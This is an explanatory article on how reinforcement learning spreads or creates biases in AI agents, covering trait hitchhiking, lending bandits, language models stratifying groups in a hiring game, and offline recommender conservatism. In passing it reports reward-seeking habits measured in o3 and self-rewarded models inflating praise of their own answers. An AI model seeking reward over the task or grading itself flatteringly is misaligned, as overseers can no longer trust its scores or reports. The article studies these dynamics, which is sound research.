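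Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. 张 reports that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described single tasks on which the success rate can jump from 0.5% to 90%. At 0.5%, a model has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, so by pass@k it already had the ability. But a user who asks only once would probably see a failure before the jump and a success after it, so the ability would seem new. The jump can be even larger on long tasks, even if the model learns no step that it could not already do. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

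By late 2026, it had also become hard to say what the base model is. Lambert's (2026) lecture slides, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describe a middle stage of training in which developers give the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with almost no ability to reason this way still exists, even inside the laboratories. Millidge estimates, in 张's summary, that this stage already takes a model about 80% of the way to where reinforcement learning will leave it.

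Some of those worked examples were produced by models trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, then used it to supply reasoning habits to the main model, R1. Comparing such a model before and after its own reinforcement learning may reveal little new behavior, because the model had already learned that behavior from the products of an earlier round.

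Reinforcement learning is no longer a minor final step in training. Lambert estimates that, on balance, it now uses more computing than pretraining. The developers of one model, Beam, pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. The 2025 results come from small models and shorter runs, so they don't settle what training on that scale can do. They do make it likely that if a model can already do something occasionally, it will learn it faster and retain more of it.

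Several people in the field still see a loss of variety. According to 张, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said on the same podcast that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same story themes and character names. Schulman also worried that many openly available models write alike because their developers trained them on output from Anthropic's Claude. A model can therefore inherit habits from another company's model as well as from human writers.

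### Which traits spread during training?

If a base model has picked up a stereotype from its text, the stereotype may grow, shrink or stay as it was during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for such changes. It turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, it reduces to

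ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is the amount of it in a given answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait.

Take an invented case. A model solves arithmetic problems about people at work, and in some answers it assumes that a nurse is a woman. The assumption has no effect on the arithmetic. Of 100 answers:

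| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the assumption | 30 | 10 |
| Without it | 30 | 30 |

Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are right, and that half of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones contain a particular assumption. The assumption then appears in 40% of all answers. If one training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.7, that share rises to 43%, since 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7 = 43. If training went on in this way until every answer was right, the share would reach 50%. The assumption spreads, though the reward never favours it, because it happens to be more common in right answers, perhaps because both came from the same kind of text. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*.

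The first test of the idea used a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. A trait that no answer showed could not spread. The second test trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from another person, some right and some wrong, and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model over 100 updates. However, it can't forecast a whole run, because ω is known only once the model has changed.

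Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, examines which pressures in training make traits more common. The researchers measured these pressures with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several models and training set-ups. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to develop reward-seeking, the habit that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.

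Suppose training has a fixed budget of 100,000 practice attempts. If they all go to one kind of puzzle, a trick for that puzzle gets 100,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds of task, each trick gets only 100 chances, while a habit that helps everywhere still gets all 100,000. The result in *Physics of RL* requires the general habit to raise scores on average and to carry over to other tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for training to favor it over the tricks. The paper's model makes some admittedly unrealistic assumptions, such as that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help an AI that is thinking about its grader.

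None of these studies measured a social stereotype, but their reasoning suggests when one would spread. In mathematics or programming, a belief about women or immigrants will seldom affect the score, so its covariance with reward should be close to zero. Training should then leave the belief roughly as it was in the base model. Developers therefore have little reason to expect reinforcement learning on checkable problems to correct a biased model. In hiring, lending or sales, however, a stereotype could earn reward in many tasks if outcomes differ between groups, and varied training might then strengthen it.

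Chance also matters, and how much seems to depend on the reward. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms and found that the main changes to a network follow a nearly straight line. They could extrapolate the end of a run from a short early part and keep more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This makes a run predictable once it has begun, but doesn't mean a second run would go the same way.

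In a small project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The runs still turned out differently. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another praised its own answer as a "full Band 10/10". With no outside check on the reward, small chance differences early in a run could grow as training continued. A checker that marks answers right or wrong limits this drift only in what it checks.

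Chance outcomes can also have lasting effects when the reward is sound, as when a lender stops lending to a small group after a few unlucky defaults. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) call this pattern the "hot stove effect" in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*.

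## Can an agent form a bias about groups that do not differ?

Suppose two groups of applicants repay loans at the same rate, p, and a lender's agent starts with no records, so it has no biased data to learn from. The agent first lends to one member of each group. After that, it lends to whichever group has the higher average repayment so far, choosing at random if the averages are equal.

| First two loans | Chance | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.5 |
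|---|---|---|---|
| Both borrowers repay | p² | 81% | 25% |
| One repays, one defaults | 2p(1 − p) | 18% | 50% |
| Both default | (1 − p)² | 1% | 25% |

If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the defaulter's group has an average of 0. The other group's average will stay above 0 however many of its later loans fail, so the agent never lends to the defaulter's group again. If both borrowers default, the agent keeps trying until one group has a repayment, then never lends to the other again. Even if both repay, later defaults can by chance lead the agent to stop lending to one group, so 18% and 50% are minimums.

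This costs the lender nothing, because the groups are equally good customers. The agent earns the same reward as it would under a fair policy, so the reward doesn't reveal the mistake. One group bears the whole loss, and which group it is depends on chance. In the terms used earlier, the agent created this bias rather than inheriting it.

### Why bad luck outlasts good luck

This is another example of the hot stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, named it in 2001 after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People return to an option they overrate, and further experience corrects their opinion, but they avoid an option they underrate, so that opinion goes uncorrected. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) mentions research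 that uses this effect to explain why people underestimate how far they can trust others. People who expect to be cheated avoid the dealings that would prove them wrong.

The effect also distorts the agent's own statistics. In 2018, Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved that when an algorithm tends to choose whatever has done well so far, the averages it collects are on the whole too low. This happens to the lender's agent even if it makes only one more loan after the first two. At p = 0.5, a group whose first borrower repaid has a 75% chance of getting the third loan, which on average lowers its record towards the true rate, but a group whose first borrower defaulted has only a 25% chance of getting the loan that would on average raise its record. Each group's expected average is therefore 0.4375 instead of 0.5, and for other repayment rates the shortfall is p(1 − p)/4. An auditor who treated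 the agent's averages as the true repayment rates would, on average, underrate both groups.

The agent can avoid getting stuck if it counts ignorance as a reason to try something. Under an *upper-confidence-bound* rule, it picks the group with the highest score, where

score = average + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of loans so far and n is the number that went to the group in question. The second term is a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer loans. Suppose group A's first borrower repays and group B's defaults. Even if A's next four borrowers all repay, B's score after those six loans is 1.89 and A's is 1.85, so B gets the seventh. A neglected group's bonus keeps growing, so the agent never gives up on a group permanently.

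When the groups are equal, this exploration has no expected cost. When they differ, the agent has to keep lending to the worse group to confirm that it is worse. If A repays 90% of the time and B 70%, the rule gives B roughly 300 of the first 10,000 loans, and about 60 more borrowers default than if every loan had gone to A. Those defaults hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. Recommender systems use similar bonuses to try out little-known items, and economists have tested one on real job applications.

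### Districts with the same crime rate

Early success can also tip an agent towards one group, without any failure by the other. The clearest model of this concerns predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to the places where past records show the most crime. Many crimes enter those records only because an officer was there to see them. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues described the process with an urn of coloured balls. In its simplest form:

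1. The urn starts with one red ball for district A and one blue ball for district B.
2. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, and district A happens to have 60% of the balls. A then gets about 60% of the patrols, and therefore about 60% of the recorded crimes and new balls. The process doesn't correct the split towards half, and each day's records make the split look justified. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its share climbs towards 100%.

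Ensign and colleagues proposed giving less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled places. When a patrol in A finds a crime, the police add a ball for A with a probability equal to B's share of the balls. When a patrol in B finds one, they add a ball for B with a probability equal to A's share. With a 60–40 split, A (60% × 40%) and B (40% × 60%) gain balls at equal rates, so the split drifts back to 50–50. In this model, crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it without such a correction. The model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

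### People in an invented city

The lender's agent never explored on purpose. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths found that a much better algorithm, *Thompson sampling*, also comes to favour one of several equal groups. An agent using it keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw. At the start, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, so each group's expected rate is 0.5. One success raises the chosen group's expected rate to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.75, while the untried groups stay at 0.5. In 50 simulations with four groups that all succeeded 90% of the time, the agent typically chose one group in most of its 40 rounds and rated it above the others.

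The policing urn helps to explain the result. If every attempt succeeds, the chance that Thompson sampling picks a given group next is exactly

(1 + that group's successes) / (number of groups + all successes)

which is the chance of drawing its colour from an urn that started with one ball per group. At a success rate of 90%, occasional failures loosen the pattern.

The same study then tested 399 people in an online game set in an invented city with four groups. In each of 40 rounds, participants picked someone to help with a small business, and they earned a cent for each success. In one condition, members of every group helped 90% of the time. Participants who chose their own helpers picked their favourite group about half the time. Afterwards, they estimated that the four groups would help 86, 67, 57 and 42 times in 100. Other participants, whose helpers were picked at random by the program,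 gave estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76. The estimates therefore differed somewhat between groups even without choice, but choosing made the differences much larger. When the true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, participants found the best group and judged the rates more accurately.

A larger experiment, with 2,005 people, tested whether choosing causes the bias. Some participants only watched the choices and results of an earlier player. Their estimates were 89, 75, 65 and 54, a slightly wider spread than among people who had chosen for themselves. Watching someone else's skewed set of experiences is evidently enough to produce the bias.

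Real stereotypes are more specific than a preference for one group. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) studied them in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* by turning the game into a hiring task with 1,310 participants. A player advises the mayor on filling 20 kinds of job, which people associate with different levels of competence and warmth. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers high on competence only, childcare aides high on warmth only, and janitors low on both. The job serves as the context, which makes the game a contextual bandit.

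Players can generalise between similar jobs. Someone who has seen a Tufa fail as a doctor may also avoid Tufas for veterinary jobs, and may keep choosing Wekis for work like garbage collection after seeing one succeed at it. The groups then end up in different kinds of job, and an onlooker could easily conclude that Wekis are good for little else. Bai and colleagues also found that stereotypes were reduced when players had less to lose by exploring, which supports their explanation.

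### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the same game. Each round has one job opening and four applicants, one from each group. The model picks an applicant and is immediately told whether the hire succeeded. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job. Each model played 30 games of 40 rounds with each type of prompt.

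To measure how far the groups end up in separate kinds of work, Wu and colleagues used a *stratification index*:

SI = 2 − the average of H over the four groups

H is the entropy, in bits, of a group's jobs across the four job types. It is 2 if the jobs are spread evenly over all four types, 1 if spread evenly over two, and 0 if all are of one type. The index therefore runs from 0, when there is no separation, to 2, when each group does only one type of job.

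| Who assigns the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because about ten hires per group rarely split evenly across job types. The models' average of 1.39 would result if each group got 85% of its jobs in one type and 15% in another. o3's score would correspond to a split of about 97.5% and 2.5%.

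Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. However, newer models do better on BBQ, a standard bias test made of separate questions. A good result on such a test is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do over a series of decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models infer more from past outcomes, while weaker ones choose more or less at random. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued in later ones.

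Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human groups, so the researchers also had to check that these biases were new. They compared the jobs each model assigned to the same group in different games, on a scale where 0 means identical assignments every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that got medical jobs in one game might get cleaning jobs in the next. This suggests that the biases came mostly from chance results within each game.

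Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, is a partial exception, scoring only 0.30 on that scale. In a separate check, Wu and colleagues asked the models for single hires, with no earlier results to learn from, and combined 400 of these choices. Claude's stratification index was 0.23, the highest of any model. Chance alone would produce an index of about 0.02 over 400 choices spread evenly among the groups. Wu and colleagues treat Claude's index as harmless because it is below the level for random assignment, but that level came from games of 40 rounds. Claude may therefore have begun with some preferences, which could account for part of its 1.79.

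When the groups were real, the models followed existing associations. Wu and colleagues replaced the invented names with "White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" and used jobs that people stereotypically link to each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash separated the groups about as strongly as before, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52, but their assignments were now similar across games, with variation scores falling to between 0.14 and 0.30. An employer who used such a model might therefore see mainly inherited bias, even though the model can also create its own.

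Guo and Xu simulated a workplace in which stereotypes emerged from a neutral start. They suggest that stereotypes may arise from interaction between agents as well as from training data. In the hiring game, however, stereotypes can form with just one model acting alone.

The models did no better when the groups did differ. In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and succeeded 75% to 85% of the time at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because 40 hires across 16 combinations of group and job type average only two or three per combination. But doubling the number of rounds didn't improve their accuracy.

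### Which remedies worked

Wu and colleagues tried changing the models' settings, the task and the instructions. Asking models to reason before answering lowered most scores slightly. Raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, made a statistically significant difference for only one of the four models, Qwen, which still scored 0.91. More randomness probably does little when a model is almost certain whom to hire. Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had mixed results.

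An explicit reward for variety worked much better. The prompt offered a bonus of 1/(1 + k) points for each hire, where k is the number of people from the same group the model had already hired for that type of job. The first hire from a group for a type of job therefore earned an extra point, the second half a point, and the third a third of a point. Every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people who had the same bonus.

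Like the bonus in the upper-confidence-bound rule, the variety bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience of a group. But the lender's agent uses its bonus only to help it choose, and that bonus fades once the agent has learned enough. The variety bonus is part of the reward, so it favours an even spread whatever the model learns. When the researchers matched each group to a type of job that really suited it, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. An employer would need to know whether the groups differed before deciding to use the bonus, but the model was supposed to find that out.

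Making success rarer also reduced the bias. When only 10% of hires succeeded, GPT-4o came close to random assignment, presumably because a failed first choice is a good reason to try someone else. But when Wu and colleagues set more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's index rose back to 0.82, or 0.60 with reasoning.

Finally, they gave the models more information about each person, in a task that assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities. Adding each refugee's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. But the index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so a model could have begun sorting people by age or education instead.

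### Learning within a conversation

None of these models changed its weights during the game. They learned *in context*, which Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, describe as handling a new task using only the information in the text input. Anything a model learned about Tufas was in the transcript of that game, and a new game began without it. The experiment therefore tests how a language model learns from rewards during a game, which is different from training a policy by reinforcement learning.

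Learning in context can distort a model's choices even when the model doesn't need to explore. Hayes and colleagues had four models choose between pairs of slot machines, showed them what both machines paid in every round, and then offered new pairings. The models tended to favour machines that had usually beaten their original partners, even when another machine paid more. In one task, a perfect player would have chosen the machine with the better relative record in 62.5% of the new pairings. The models did so 72% of the time, and 93% when the prompt had pointed out the better payout in each round. If models judge people in the same way, a group could suffer merely because it was earlier compared with a stronger one.

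Letting a model think before it acts may not solve the problem. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that in standard bandit tasks, thinking made models explore more like people, who mix random choices with deliberately trying less familiar options. But in the hiring game, the reasoning model o3 had the highest score of all. Exploring like a person is also a modest goal, since people in the same game scored more than three times as high as random assignment.

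The mechanism should carry over to agents that do update their weights. The lender's agent and Thompson sampling involve no language model, yet both can favour one of two identical groups because they see only the results of their own choices and lean towards whatever has worked. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the figure of 1.39 reflects how readily certain language models generalise from a handful of outcomes, and Wu and colleagues did not train any model on the game. A trained agent usually gets far more than 40 attempts, and its designers can build in exploration. Real employers also have to wait months to learn whether a hire has worked out, which would slow both the formation of a bias and its correction.

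A trained agent could do more harm in one respect, because all its copies would disadvantage the same group, whereas separate conversations with a language model would favour different groups by chance and the disadvantages would partly even out across a society. A language model with a lasting memory falls somewhere in between, because it can carry its early impressions into later decisions. Results from people who watched another player's game in Toma City suggest that such impressions could also spread between agents, since an agent that learns from an earlier agent's records also receives the results of that agent's early luck.

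## What does an agent take over from records of past decisions?

Records of past decisions show what followed each choice, but not what would have followed the alternatives. If a video service showed a user only cooking clips last year, its logs don't show whether the user would have enjoyed chess clips. An agent that learns offline, from those logs alone, has to guess because it can't show the user a chess clip to find out.

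Companies accept this limit partly because logs are cheap. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, point out that services can collect such data simply by recording what users do. One common way to learn from logs is Q-learning:

1. The logging policy, written β, makes its decisions. For each one, the service stores the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
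2. The agent's network starts with arbitrary values of Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards.
3. For each record, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action.
4. After many passes over the same records, the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state. Only then does it meet real users.

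The trouble starts in step 3, because the best-looking next action may be one that the logging policy never took in that state.

### Overestimation

Suppose three videos are each worth 0.5 to a user. The logs contain plenty of data on the first and almost none on the other two, and the network's estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the highest, which is 0.2 too high. An agent that learned online would show that video, receive less reward than it had estimated and lower its estimate. Offline, the error stays, and step 3 passes it on to the values of earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that estimates 0.7 for every future video values an endless session at 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, when the true value is 5.

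The underlying problem is *distribution shift*, which means that the situations and actions in the training data differ from those the policy encounters or causes in use. The problem gets worse over a series of decisions because one unusual recommendation leads to an unusual viewing history, for which the agent's estimates are even less accurate.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* that a recommender may overrate items that seldom appear in the logs. So an offline agent without any safeguard may favor options that were rarely chosen in the past, because it overestimates their value, rather than simply repeat past decisions.

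### How the standard cure preserves history

Most offline methods deal with overestimation through *conservatism*, which means marking down actions that the records rarely contain. It has three main forms:

- **Staying close to the logging policy.** Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) learns which actions are likely in the records and restricts the agent to them.
- **Lowering the values of unseen actions.** Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a term to training that pushes down Q for actions missing from the data.
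- **Subtracting an uncertainty penalty.** Model-based Offline Policy Optimization (MOPO) builds a simulator from the records and trains the agent inside it, with a lower reward wherever the simulator is unsure.

MOPO's penalised reward is

r̃ = r̂ − λp

where r̂ is the estimated reward, p measures uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent is. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models on the same records and see how far they disagree. Here is an invented case with two videos:

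| | Estimate r̂ | Penalty p | r̃ when λ = 1 | r̃ when λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely shown video | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Popular video | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

At λ = 1 the popular video ranks first, although the agent estimates that the rare one is better. The rare video ranks first only when λ is below about 0.44. The penalty depends on how little anyone has tried a video, so one that earlier recommenders ignored for no good reason is penalised in the same way as one they dropped because people disliked it.

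The same calculation can preserve a discriminatory price. Suppose the staff of the lender described earlier charged group B 8% and group A 7% at equal risk. An agent that learns from their records estimates that a 7% offer earns $550 and an 8% offer $500 from either group, because more people accept the lower rate. It then subtracts a penalty of $20 for a rate that appears often in a group's records and $200 for one that doesn't appear. For group B, that leaves $480 at 8% and $350 at 7%, so the agent keeps charging the higher rate.

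| | 7% offer | 8% offer | Agent charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 550 − 20 = $530 | 500 − 200 = $300 | 7% |
| Group B | 550 − 200 = $350 | 500 − 20 = $480 | 8% |

The agent has inherited the whole surcharge, even though the reward favours neither group, and the lender earns $50 less per offer to group B than it could. This happens only if the agent can tell the groups apart, from the group label or from features correlated with it. If it couldn't, the combined records would cover both rates well, and it would offer everyone 7%.

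Experiments with simulated robots show that the records can strongly outweigh the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on false rewards: zero for everything, random numbers, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Some of the agents trained on false rewards still performed well. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

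Recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so the long ones are mostly successful. A conservative agent, which tries to stay within familiar situations, therefore learns to stay upright even when its rewards are false. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. It helped much less with another robot whose recordings all had the same length, and agents with false rewards mostly did no better there than the policy that produced the recordings.

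The data in these tasks happened to favour good behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that data can also favour bad behaviour, and that then even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. So a lender that gives its agent a perfectly fair reward can't assume that the agent won't repeat the habits in the lender's records.

### The Matthew effect in recommendations

Gao and colleagues studied how conservatism affects recommendations. They call the result a *Matthew effect*, in which popular items gain more exposure and unpopular ones lose theirs.

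Gao and colleagues first tested whether repetition puts users off, using two sets of logs. One contains about 322 million interactions by 27,285 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou over a month in 2022. The other contains about 1.1 billion plays by 120,322 users of the music site Last.fm between January 2013 and August 2014. For each user and day, they divided the number of plays by the number of different items or categories played. Someone who plays 20 videos from three categories has a category repeat rate of 6.67. They then checked whether the user came back the next day.

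Very active users are likely to return whatever they play, so the comparison was between users with similar numbers of daily plays. In nearly every such group, users with higher repeat rates were less likely to return. But the data are observational, and the comparison adjusts only for activity. Users who are already losing interest may fall back on a few familiar artists, so boredom could be causing the repetition.

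Next, they trained MOPO with different values of λ. As λ rose, users liked each video more on average, but more of the recommendations came from the categories that dominated the training data. Their correction, called DORL, adds a second term:

r̃ = r̂ − λ₁P_U + λ₂P_E, with P_E = H(β) − log(number of items)

P_U is the uncertainty penalty, and H(β) is the entropy, in bits, of the logging policy's choices in the current state, the same measure of spread as in the hiring game. With four videos, P_E is 0 if the logging policy showed all four equally often after a certain viewing history, and −2 if it always showed the same one. P_E depends on the state and not on the video the agent picks next, so it works indirectly, by steering the agent towards viewing histories after which earlier recommenders had tried many different videos.

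Gao and colleagues tested DORL on simulated users built from KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched almost all of 3,327 videos. A simulated user quits when a category comes up again too soon, or after 30 videos. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) later used the same test in *DARLR* for a method that keeps revising its reward estimates during training by averaging over similar users. They also trained an "ideal" agent on the users' true responses, which no real developer would have.

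| Agent, tested on KuaiRec | Total reward | Reward per video | Videos before quitting | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (MBPO) | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| Uncertainty penalty and entropy term (DORL) | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |
| Revised reward estimates (DARLR) | 35.2 | 1.26 | 27.4 | 49% |
| Ideal | 36.7 | 1.56 | 23.6 | 56% |

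The first three rows support the claim that conservatism concentrates recommendations and that the entropy term undoes this. The pattern was similar but weaker on a second dataset, KuaiRand, where DORL's total reward was 11.9 and MOPO's was 10.9. DORL's advantage also depends on the rule for when simulated users quit. Other methods could beat it when Gao and colleagues made those users more tolerant of repetition.

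On both datasets, the ideal agent recommended items from the dominant categories more often than MOPO did. Those categories were evidently popular partly because people liked them. MOPO's failure therefore can't simply be that it recommended them too often, and a low share of recommendations from those categories doesn't prove that an agent is uninfluenced by its records. Even the ideal agent may have inherited some historical bias, since earlier recommendations could have shaped the tastes it learned to serve.

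### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Newer recommenders have mostly kept the penalties and tried to improve the estimates. Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Balancing Revisited*, predict rewards with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, and add a further term that favours variety over the whole session. On KuaiRand, this method earned a total reward of 14.1, which fell to 11.3 without the variety terms. The study doesn't measure how far popular categories dominate. This gap matters because *FairDiff* (2026) reports that diffusion recommenders that don't use reinforcement learning did better on popular items and worse on rarely shown ones than every other method in its comparison.

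A different approach gives up conservatism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent always plays the first machine, even if the second would pay every time. The paper's own agent trains to do well on average across many possible payout rates for the second machine. It learns to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. It loses a little when the second machine is worse and gains much more when it is clearly better. A full version of the method roughly matched the leading conservative algorithms across 33 datasets, and on realistic tasks it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

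Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which will keep learning in use should finish offline training still able to try a range of actions, because actions that training has almost ruled out may be hard to recover later, even if experience would show that they are good. For a lender or a hospital, this means that some applicants or patients will receive actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

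### Giving rare records more weight

*Importance weighting* is a different cure for distribution shift. It multiplies the reward in each record by

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

which is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the logging policy's. The average of the weighted rewards estimates how well the new policy would do. Suppose the logging policy showed a popular video 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and a new policy would show each half the time.

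| | Popular video | Rare video |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Times watched to the end | 540 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| Weighted total | 300 | 400 |

The estimate is 700 / 1,000, or 70%, which is what an even mix of a 60% video and an 80% video should achieve. The plain average of the records is 62% because most of them are for the popular video.

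*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates how weighting the logged data affects what an agent learns. There are ten items, and item i earns a reward of i. The logging policy favours the worst items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without weighting, the agent learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the logs. It therefore favours the middle of the range, choosing items 5 and 6 about 14% of the time each and item 10 less than 5% of the time. With weighting to correct for the logging policy, it learns to choose item 10. YouTube has used a version of this correction in its recommender.

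Weighting gives unreliable estimates when an action is rare in the records. If the logging policy had shown the rare video 1% of the time, each of its ten records would have a weight of 50, and one extra viewer would raise the estimate by five percentage points. In Gao and colleagues' tests on KuaiRand, an agent trained with weighting earned a total reward of 3.6, compared with 10.9 for the same kind of agent trained without it. They attribute the lower reward to the instability of weighting.

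Engineers often respond by capping the weights, which brings back some of the old skew. With a cap of 10, the ten rare records would contribute 8 percentage points to the estimate instead of the 40 they should. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) reports a gap between weighted estimates and the logging policy's actual returns and attributes it to capped weights and errors in estimating what the logging policy would have done.

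Another response is to deploy a new policy only if it is very likely to do at least as well as the current one. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) defines a "safe" policy this way. This rule protects users and revenue from a bad update, but it doesn't require the new policy to remove any disparity that the current one has.

### Actions that nobody tried

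Weighting cannot correct for an action that the logging policy never took, because there are no records of that action to weight. Suppose the 1,000 records all concern the popular video, and 600 viewers watched it to the end. The weight is 0.5 / 1, so the estimate for the even mix is 30%, although the true figure is still 70%. The missing 40 points are the rare video's contribution, which the method counts as zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the error always equals the expected reward from the untried actions.

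Scoring untried actions as zero can harm or favour them, depending on the reward scale the designers choose. If rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible score, so untried actions look perfect. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a bad policy with a true average reward of −0.7 uses untried actions 60% of the time. If those actions all earn −1, the method misses 0.6 of the loss and estimates the average at −0.1, the same as for a good policy. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

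Researchers have compared three ways to handle actions that the old decision-maker never tried. The agent can avoid these actions altogether, but it then misses the best action whenever the old decision-maker overlooked it. It can predict the missing rewards from similar cases, but its choices then depend on how accurate the predictions are. Or developers can restrict the agent to policies that seldom use untried actions, which worked particularly well in the researchers' tests but also keeps the agent close to the old choices.

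Some fixed rules still produce useful evidence near their cut-offs. If a lender charges 7% to everyone with a credit score of 700 or more and 9% to everyone below, applicants at 699 and 701 are nearly alike but pay different rates. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops a way to use such comparisons, though they reveal little about people far from the cut-off.

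### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Both conservatism and weighting assume that the records contain everything relevant to the old decisions, but people often act on things they don't write down. When an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the result, statisticians call it an *unmeasured confounder*.

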